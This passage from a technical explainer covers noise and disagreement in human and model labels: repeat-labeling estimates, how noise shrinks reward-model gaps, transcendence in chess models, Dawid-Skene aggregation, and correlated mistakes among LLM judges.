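Filtering for agreement keeps comparisons where one response is plainly better, but also those where most labelers share a bias. If nearly everyone prefers a flattering answer to a more accurate one, that comparison passes. All ten of TASTE's researchers came through two organizations, so a taste common to those organizations would pass too. The filter also removes comparisons on which people hold stable, opposing views. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object that this hides opinions that a system's users still hold. A reward model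 trained on the filtered data will still have to score contested responses during RLHF, based on what it learned from comparisons where labelers agreed.

### Asking the same person twice

Instead of removing disagreement, Gordon and colleagues estimate how much of it is noise. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same example many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. Let p be the chance that any single answer differs from it. With two possible labels, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore

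r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that labelers marked as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of labelers called toxic, labelers contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%.

Slips pull vote shares toward an even split because more people slip out of the larger group than into it. If v is the observed vote share and p is the chance that a labeler slips, the share of primary labels is (v − p) / (1 − 2p). If a comment splits labelers 60 to 40, their primary labels would split about 65 to 35. Without slips, agreement on that comment would rise only from 52% to 55%, so most of the disagreement is stable.

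To see how this varies by task, Gordon and colleagues measured how often an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label matches individual labels, and how often it would match primary labels. The last column below gives the share of its misses that are due to slips.

| Task | Matches individual labels | Matches primary labels | Misses due to slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
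| Judging the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Naming objects in small photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |

Only the adult-content row uses real repeated labels. For the other rows, Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's answers from those of similar people and treated the prediction errors as slips. This is a rough substitute that can count an unusual but firmly held opinion as a slip. On the adult-content task, it would attribute 21% of the misses to slips instead of 2%.

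The correction for the toxicity data is also incomplete. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction brought measured accuracy 27.4% closer to the right value, leaving most of the gap. They also acknowledge that scoring a model against a single primary label may be too strict, because a person who wavers between two labels may be content with either.

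If the people labeling preference data had no stable differences, two of them would agree as often as one labeler agrees with their own earlier choice. Suppose different labelers agree on 73% of comparisons, and each repeats their own choice 85% of the time. If slips are equally likely on every comparison, the choice each labeler makes most often is the same for two labelers in (0.73 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 83% of comparisons. More careful labeling could then remove the noise, which accounts for about 10 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, but the other 17 would remain. Few developers can do this calculation because widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same response by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

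### Do some labels record no preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled answer to return to, although the idea of a primary label assumes they do. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, which people give because someone asked, without having an opinion. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

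Their evidence includes PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where someone rated an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

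PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, includes pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One labeler gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The 16.7% figure is based on only three pairs, so one badly matched pair could change it a lot.

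The 57% is a share of cases that Ghafouri and colleagues had already picked for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most labels reflect no real preference. The classification also depends on the judgment that a greeting gives nobody a reason to prefer anything. And these are ratings, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person who uses the scale erratically might still choose the same response every time when both are on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a finding that ratings and rankings imply significantly different preferences, so neither format is a safe substitute for the other.

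If people without a preference choose at random, the damage is limited. The vote share will be near 50%, and a reward model with enough data will learn to score the responses about equally. It's worse if they choose based on a cue, such as the wording or which response came first. Their choices then look like a real preference, and the reward model learns to reward the cue.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among labelers who pass attention checks, and that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict it. This is their reply to the objection that the labelers weren't paying attention and better screening would fix the problem. They also argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, in response to the objection that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for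 instance by giving each labeler their own error rate. A developer can't tell from an error rate alone which answers to discard and which questions to ask again in better words.

Their data can't show how much this matters for RLHF, and they leave open whether removing unstable labels improves a reward model. A direct test would show labelers a random sample of comparisons again some weeks later, with the order of the responses swapped and some of the instructions reworded. Developers could then train one reward model on all the comparisons and another on an equal number of stable ones, and test how well each predicts new people's repeated choices. The test would need to include comparisons on which people changed their minds, where the right prediction is close to 50%, because leaving them out would favor the second model.

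## How can a model be more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

A model learns from many labels, and random errors in them tend to cancel out. If each labeler is right 84% of the time and makes errors independently of the others, a model trained on enough of their labels can be right on every example. The model still learns the errors that labelers share, because those don't cancel out.

### What the loss asks for

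Training changes a model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each step. Suppose a classifier computes a number z for a comment and turns it into a probability of "rude", p = σ(z). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 if the labeler chose "rude" and 0 otherwise. If "rude" has a vote share of v, the average gradient over all labelers is

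v(p − 1) + (1 − v)p = p − v.

Suppose 75% of people call a comment rude. When the model predicts p = 0.60, the average gradient is −0.15, and training moves against the gradient, so p rises. At p = 0.75, each "rude" label has a gradient of −0.25 and each "not rude" label has a gradient of +0.75. There are three times as many "rude" labels, so the average gradient is zero. More labels from the same people would still move p up and down, but would not change it on average.

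Real datasets often have only one label per comment. A large network can memorize that label and lower its loss by moving p toward 0 or 1 to match it, but this doesn't help with new comments. If every comment splits labelers 75 to 25, the lowest average loss those vote shares allow is 0.56, so a training loss well below that means the model is fitting particular labels.

The gradient also suggests that memorization happens late in training. Suppose 84 of 100 similar comments are labeled "rude" and 16 "not rude". At p = 0.5, every label pushes equally hard, so the 84 outweigh the 16 and the model quickly learns from the words the comments share. Once p reaches 0.84, the pushes from the two groups cancel, and the loss can fall further only if the model uses details that distinguish one comment from another. Networks therefore tend to fit the shared pattern first and memorize slips later. This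 is one reason developers stop training when accuracy on held-out labels stops improving, including when the labeler is a weaker model.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model that has learned the vote shares isn't automatically more accurate than its labelers. If it picks answers at random in proportion to its probabilities, it will be right 84% of the time, just as they are. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model reproducing the average of its labelers' probabilities can't score higher than the best labeler, provided that every labeler is equally likely to label any given example.

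To do better, the model has to favor its most likely answer. A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it does this. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely answer. Choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a majority vote among the labelers, even if each example has only one label, because the model pools labels from similar examples.

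Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training small language models to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. None of the models received the board position as input. After about 15 moves, most positions appear only once in the data, so a model has to generalize from other positions.

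At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, that is 500 points above the best players in its data, an advantage that gives an expected score of about 95%. At a temperature of 1, no model surpassed the best players in its data.

Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if the players usually chose reasonable moves and occasionally made different blunders.

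The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied, which would matter because a vote helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. They found that moves in common positions varied less when the data included stronger players. But with only three models, it's hard to rule out other explanations. They also stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

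### When the labelers know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this canceling of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. The paper tests all three with simulated experts who write about a network of invented facts.

In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen wrong answer for each of the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. Four fifths of the answers in its training data were false, but they were scattered among many possibilities, so the true answer was usually the most common. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that with K possible labels and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones,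 a model can still learn the right answers until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. People's mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, so the limit for real labels will usually be lower.

Skill selection relies on experts writing mostly about what they know. In this experiment, each expert knew some parts of the network and wrote less about the others. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Skill selection may not help much with ordinary labeling, because developers choose who labels what. A cryptographer who has to judge legal answers produces as many legal labels as a lawyer. Developers could get some of the benefit by assigning examples according to expertise or letting labelers skip them.

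In skill generalization, a model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. One expert might know which town someone was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. The model got 34% of such questions right, while simple word associations would have given 20%. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. Unlike denoising and selection, generalization can produce a correct answer that no labeler gave, but it was much less reliable.

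### How many more labels does random noise require?

In 1988, Angluin and Laird analyzed a simple case in which each label has the same chance η of being flipped, with η below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates their proof. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of examples. It disagrees with a label if the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or if the classifier is right and the label is wrong:

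disagreement = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

At η = 0.16, a perfect classifier disagrees with 16% of the labels, while one that is wrong on 10% of examples disagrees with 22.8%. A lower true error always means less disagreement, so with enough labels, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also closest to the ground truth.

If every labeler made random mistakes 16% of the time, two of them would agree 73% of the time, which is about what researchers found in early preference data. But some of the disagreement in that data comes from differences of view, so the 16% figure only illustrates how much random error would lower agreement.

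Label noise shrinks the measured differences between classifiers, so detecting them takes more labels. At a noise rate of η = 0.16, a difference of 10 points in true error becomes a difference of 6.8 points in disagreement with the labels. The number of labels needed is proportional to one over the square of the difference, so noise multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2η)². This is 2.2 times as many labels at η = 0.16 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough.

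The full theorem concerns a choice among N classifiers, one of which is perfect. Picking the one that best fits the labels gives a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For a million classifiers, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 30,000 labels at η = 0.16 and 350,000 at η = 0.4. That many labels are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. If the labels were perfectly clean, far fewer than the formula gives at η = 0 would do, because a single mismatch would rule out a classifier.

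The result changes if one label flips more often than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that this moves the point at which the best classifier switches its answer. Let a be the chance that "rude" flips to "not rude", and let b be the chance of the reverse. The classifier that best fits the noisy labels says "rude" only if the clean probability of "rude" is above

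(1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

When a and b are equal, this is one half, so nothing changes. If labelers miss 30% of rude comments but never call a polite one rude, it is 0.71, and the classifier will miss many comments that are probably rude. More labels won't fix this, but developers who know the two rates can correct for it by having the model classify a comment as rude whenever the probability it learned from the noisy labels is above 0.35 instead of 0.5.

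### Noise that depends on the example

Labelers usually find some examples harder than others. Diochnos describes a model of this called Massart noise, in which each example x has its own flip rate η(x), always below one half. The most common label is still right on every example, so a flexible enough model with enough data could learn the right answers. But a classifier that makes fewer mistakes may no longer fit the labels better than one that makes more.

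Suppose classifier A is wrong on 10% of examples, all easy ones that labelers never get wrong. Classifier B is wrong on 20% of examples, all hard ones that labelers get wrong 45% of the time. An error on example x adds 1 − 2η(x) to the expected disagreement with its label, where η(x) is the probability that the label is wrong. A's errors therefore add 10 percentage points to its disagreement with the labels, while B's add only 2 (20 × 0.1). If training can produce only A or B, it will produce B, even though B makes twice as many mistakes.

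If labelers get an example wrong more than half the time, 1 − 2η(x) is negative. The classifier then fits the labels better by making the same mistake, so it learns the error the labelers share. Collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer.

### What noise does to a reward model

The same calculation works for preferences. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of responses A and B, so that labelers would choose A with probability σ(Δ) if nobody slipped. With a flip rate of η, the data shows A as the choice with probability

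(1 − η)σ(Δ) + η(1 − σ(Δ)) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(Δ).

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the general form of this equation for any label with two values. The result is above 50% exactly when Δ is positive, and it increases with Δ, so the better response still wins more often. But a reward model that ignores the noise will learn a smaller gap. The last column shows the gap that best fits each pair on its own when η = 0.16:

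| True gap | A chosen without slips | A chosen with 16% flips | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 1.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 84% | 1.65 |

However much better A is, the learned gap can't exceed 1.66. The gap of 1.1 keeps about two thirds of its size and the gap of 6 only about a quarter, so a much better response earns little more reward than a somewhat better one. Developers could compensate in RLHF by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, if all gaps shrank by the same proportion, but this can't correct uneven shrinkage.

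Real flip rates probably vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate rate for each pair from the prompt and the two responses. It assumes that people's underlying preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that noise mostly comes from outside causes such as distraction. The estimates depend on those assumptions, because the choices alone don't show why people disagreed.

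To see how much random noise hurts in practice, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deliberately corrupts the labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate how strongly they prefer one response to another, on a seven-point scale. It then tests the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with clean labels:

| Training labels replaced at random | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
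|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Replacing half the labels with random ratings does less damage than flipping half of them, which would leave no information about which response is better. A random rating on this scale favors the wrong response three times in seven, so the replacement reverses only about 21% of preferences. It also halves the differences between classifiers, which by the label-cost formula is roughly equivalent to having a quarter as much data.

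Accuracy was 84.6% when the experiment instead moved every rating one step up or down, which can make a preference look stronger or weaker but never reverses it. Small differences between these results probably don't mean much, since accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 61.9% with half the labels replaced to 72.4% with three quarters replaced. The models also fit their own training labels less well as random noise increased, which suggests that they hadn't memorized most of the corrupted labels after five passes through the data.

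Estimating the noise in an existing dataset is harder. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applies Cleanlab, a program for finding suspicious labels, to HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and flags 39% of the labels. If all of these were random flips, two labelers would agree only 52% of the time. Many of the flagged labels may therefore be close calls or minority views rather than mistakes.

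### What reward models memorize

To find out which preferences a reward model memorizes, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same model on 25 subsets of the data. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. They measured memorization as the probability the model gave the labeler's choice when it had trained on that comparison, minus the probability when it hadn't. They did this for PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also used, and for a second dataset, Community.

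The models memorized many exceptions to simple rules. They generally predicted that people would prefer longer responses and ones that complied with the request. When a labeler chose a very short answer or a refusal, the models often predicted the choice only if they had trained on that comparison. In PRISM, the most memorized comparisons included some where the labeler chose a one-word response.

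A memorized label may be correct. A labeler may have good reasons to prefer a one-word answer to a simple question, and other people may agree. But if the model can't distinguish the cases where short answers are better, it treats that label like a mistake. Training can then reduce the loss by memorizing the example while the model still rewards length everywhere else. More labels of the same kind might not help unless they also show when longer answers aren't better.

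Verhoeven and colleagues also found more memorization when people strongly preferred one response. They consider this a waste, because a model should be able to learn a general rule for obvious preferences and memorize only difficult cases. In PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may partly explain the result. But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the models didn't receive that information directly.

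Some of what the models learned came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, they picked up the styles of the 21 chatbots that wrote the responses. In Community, they were worse at predicting new choices by a group of less educated users, almost all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found these links by fitting a statistical model to the memorization scores, which doesn't prove what caused the memorization. The reward models were small, with about a billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

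### A model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists found something similar decades before reward models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgments by 29 clinical psychologists of whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted a separate linear formula to predict each psychologist's ratings from these scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

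The formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists did in 25 of 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formulas were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg attributed this to the psychologists' inconsistency, which a formula doesn't share. But the formulas also missed some valid information that the psychologists used. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with their formulas' predictions. If the rest of the variation in the ratings had been pure noise, the ratings' correlation with the diagnoses would have been about 0.24 (0.31 × 0.77), but it was 0.28.

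Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared five sets of judgements and found that formulas beat the judges in all of them. But Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each score should count for or against the outcome:

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
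| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average correlations with the real outcomes. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, on everything except the ellipses, so it's hard to argue that the formulas worked by extracting each judge's expertise and removing the noise. The judges mostly needed to know whether a higher score predicted a higher or lower outcome, and a formula could then add the scores consistently.

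*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined the results of many such studies and again found that formulas fitted to judges' judgments did better than the judges. The advantage was larger when the outcome was objective than when it was a subjective rating or a test score.

For Goldberg's psychologists, averaging worked even better. The average of all 29 ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to that average. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so there was little left for the formula to remove. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that explains part of such a gap. If judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a model of their judgements will repeat it.

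## What does combining several labelers recover, and what does it miss?

Combining several labels for one example removes random errors and keeps shared ones, as training on many labels does. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three labelers are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 59% of examples and exactly two on another 34%, so the majority is right on 93%. With five such labelers, the majority is right on 97%.

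### When mistakes overlap

Real labelers tend to slip on the same examples. The correlation between two labelers' mistakes, ρ, is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are always wrong together. To see what this costs, take the share of k labelers who are wrong on an example. If V is the variance of one labeler's mistakes, the variance of that share is V(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent labelers it would be V/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of labelers:

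n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, five labelers provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones. Each additional labeler helps less, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise treated a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

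The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Here are two crowds with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation:

| | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often labelers are right | 100% on half the examples, 68% on the rest | 89.3% on nine tenths of the examples, 36% on the rest |
| Accuracy of one labeler | 84% | 84% |
| Correlation between mistakes | 0.19 | 0.19 |
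| Highest possible effective number | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | 100% | 90% |

In the first crowd, some examples are harder than others, but most labelers still get each one right, so a majority vote with enough labelers removes every mistake. In the second crowd, most labelers make the same mistake on a tenth of the examples, so adding labelers makes the vote on those examples more likely to be wrong.

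### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Developers often use several models as labelers in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 examples of natural language inference, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent labelers. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent labelers with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

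By the same formula, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labelers on Kohli's three datasets. That comparison favors people, though, because the correct answer was defined as the majority answer of those same people, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models on pairs of responses, each with a reference label marking the better one. Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, produced ten sets of labels that were equivalent to 3.5 independent labelers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent labelers. Some of this overlap could come from errors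 in the reference labels, since three accurate models will all seem wrong when the reference label is wrong.

The majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, despite their low effective number. A mixed group of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent labelers, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. In another test, Hossain and colleagues took the small models' ten sets of labels and reversed the reference labels on examples where some of those sets strongly supported the response that the reversal made wrong. Reversing a fifth of the reference labels made the majority votes less accurate, yet the models looked more independent, as the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

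### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

A majority vote gives every labeler the same weight, even if one is careful and two are careless. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeler's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They applied the method to patient records, where several doctors may record the same fact differently.

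Each labeler has a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often that person gives each label for each true label. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at these matrices and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the matrices, and how common each label is, to calculate the probability of each true label for every example.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the matrices and how common each label is.

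For the second step, suppose three comments currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of being rude, and a labeler called only the first two rude. The estimated chance that this labeler recognizes a rude comment is (0.9 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 75%. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the first step in which one labeler outweighs two. Applied to comments, 20% of which are rude, it looks like this:

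| | Says "rude" if the comment is rude | Says "rude" if it isn't | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 75% | 40% | Rude |
| Labeler 2 | 65% | 30% | Rude |
| Labeler 3 | 90% | 20% | Not rude |

If the comment is rude, the third labeler made a rare mistake. The weight for "rude" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight for "not rude" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first by the sum gives an 11% probability that the comment is rude, although two of the three labelers said it was. The probability is low partly because rude comments are uncommon. If half of all comments were rude, it would be 34%, so "not rude" would still be more likely.

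The method can also use labelers who look bad by other measures. Someone who is too quick to call comments rude may rarely agree with the others, but a "not rude" from that person is strong evidence. A labeler who says "rude" 90% of the time regardless of the comment has no effect on the result.

### Why the algorithm works, and when it doesn't

We can estimate how accurate labelers are without an answer key by measuring how often they agree. Suppose each labeler is equally accurate on both labels, and their mistakes are independent. Two labelers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability (1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)) / 2. If labelers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, A and B agree on 74% of examples, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

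The calculation can also be reversed to find accuracy from agreement rates. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is labeler A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and a is 90%.

But 2a − 1 could also be −0.8, which would mean A is right only 10% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which swapping the two true labels and adjusting every labeler's error rates to match leaves the data unchanged. We therefore have to assume whether at least one informative labeler does better or worse than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024) builds in this assumption by starting its estimate of every labeler's accuracy between 50% and 100%. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many labelers are reliably wrong, the algorithm can't separate true answers from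 false ones.

The other main assumption is that, once the true label is fixed, one labeler's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The basic algorithm also assumes that each labeler has the same error rates on easy and hard examples. The mistakes of Kohli's models were far from independent, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. At best, on another dataset, it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent labelers would have achieved.

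More labelers don't always fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes an extreme case. When the true label is 1, nearly all labelers lean the same way, but which way is random. When it is 0, they split about evenly. Each vote on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the true label, so a method that assumes independence gets no information from any number of votes, while one that checks whether the votes agree with each other is almost always right.

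Their method, which models how labelers influence or resemble one another, did better than the older ones on three real tasks, but it still has to assume a particular form of dependence. *CARE* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which something other than quality affects all the labelers' scores. If every labeler likes long responses, for example, a method that looks for a single hidden cause of their agreement may find a mixture of quality and length.

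### More labels per example, or more examples?

Repeated labels cost money that could pay for new examples. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares spending 12,000 labels on 12,000 examples with spending them on 4,000 examples, three labels each. The rule from the analysis of random noise, that each label is worth about (1 − 2η)² clean ones, gives a rough idea of which is better for training when mistakes are independent:

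| Chance that a label is wrong | 12,000 examples labeled once | 4,000 examples labeled three times |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | worth about 5,500 clean labels | worth about 3,000 |
| 40% | worth about 480 | worth about 350 |

Labeling new examples is better in both rows because a model already averages over labels from similar examples, so it doesn't need several labels for each one. But this assumes that examples are free. If finding an example costs as much as labeling it once, the same budget covers 6,000 examples with one label each or 3,000 with three. Single labels are still better at a 16% error rate (2,800 against 2,200), but three labels are slightly better at 40% (263 against 240). *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, it is better to label many examples once, as long as the labelers are good enough.

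Some repetition is still useful, because measuring agreement or estimating a labeler's error rates requires examples that several people have labeled. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice* (2023), a study of labelers drawing boxes around objects in images, found that repeating a moderate share of the labels didn't hurt the trained model, but that repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that took account of the different labelers.

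### The error that labelers have in common

Suppose two teachers grade an essay 6 and 8. If it deserves a 7, their errors are −1 and +1. If it deserves a 4, their errors are +2 and +4. The errors differ by 2 in both cases, and that difference is all we can learn about them from the grades. Grades from a hundred more teachers would show how each grader differs from the rest, but not how far the group is from the right grade.

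The same is true for yes-or-no labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if mistakes can be correlated in any way, a set of votes is consistent with every possible share of truly positive examples, from 0% to 100%. This is because the votes may be unrelated to the truth, in which case they would look the same whatever the true share was. It doesn't help to assume that positive examples get at least as many positive votes as negative examples do, because the two could still get equally many.

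Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this missing information can change a practical decision. In their setup, a developer trains a student model on labels from several less accurate supervisors and must decide how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds that look identical to the developer.

Each example has three coin flips, u, z and v, whose values are either +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use only u and z, so it drops the part of each label that depends on v.

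| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Mean squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Mean squared error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

In World 1, the student is worse than supervisor 1, so the developer should use that supervisor's labels directly. In World 2, the student is better than supervisor 1, and the best weights are reversed. The labels are the same in both worlds, so the developer can't find out which world this is by collecting more unlabeled data or training more students.

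Combining the supervisors still helps. With equal weights, the student's error is 2.25 in either world, lower than either supervisor's error. The best weights would reduce it to 2, so the developer loses 0.25 by not knowing which world is real. Li and Cai prove that no method without verified labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss across the two worlds.

### When the labeler who is right scores worst

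Suppose labelers A and B follow the same faulty rule, so they agree on every example, and their answers are right 70% of the time. Labeler C is always right, so A and B each agree with C on 70% of examples.

The formula for recovering accuracy from agreement then estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C is 70% accurate, the reverse of the truth. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would give the same estimates, because two independent labelers who were each right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of examples. A majority vote picks A and B's label whenever C disagrees with them. A company that paid labelers for matching the majority would pay C the least, and might drop C from the project.

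Some training methods now use agreement to decide which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) labels steps of biological reasoning as correct or incorrect by majority vote, and treats a label as more reliable when its sources agree. The method has some protection against shared mistakes because some sources judge a step by finishing the reasoning from that point and comparing the result with a known answer, and because the training data deliberately includes steps on which the sources disagree.

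### What verified labels add, and what they cost

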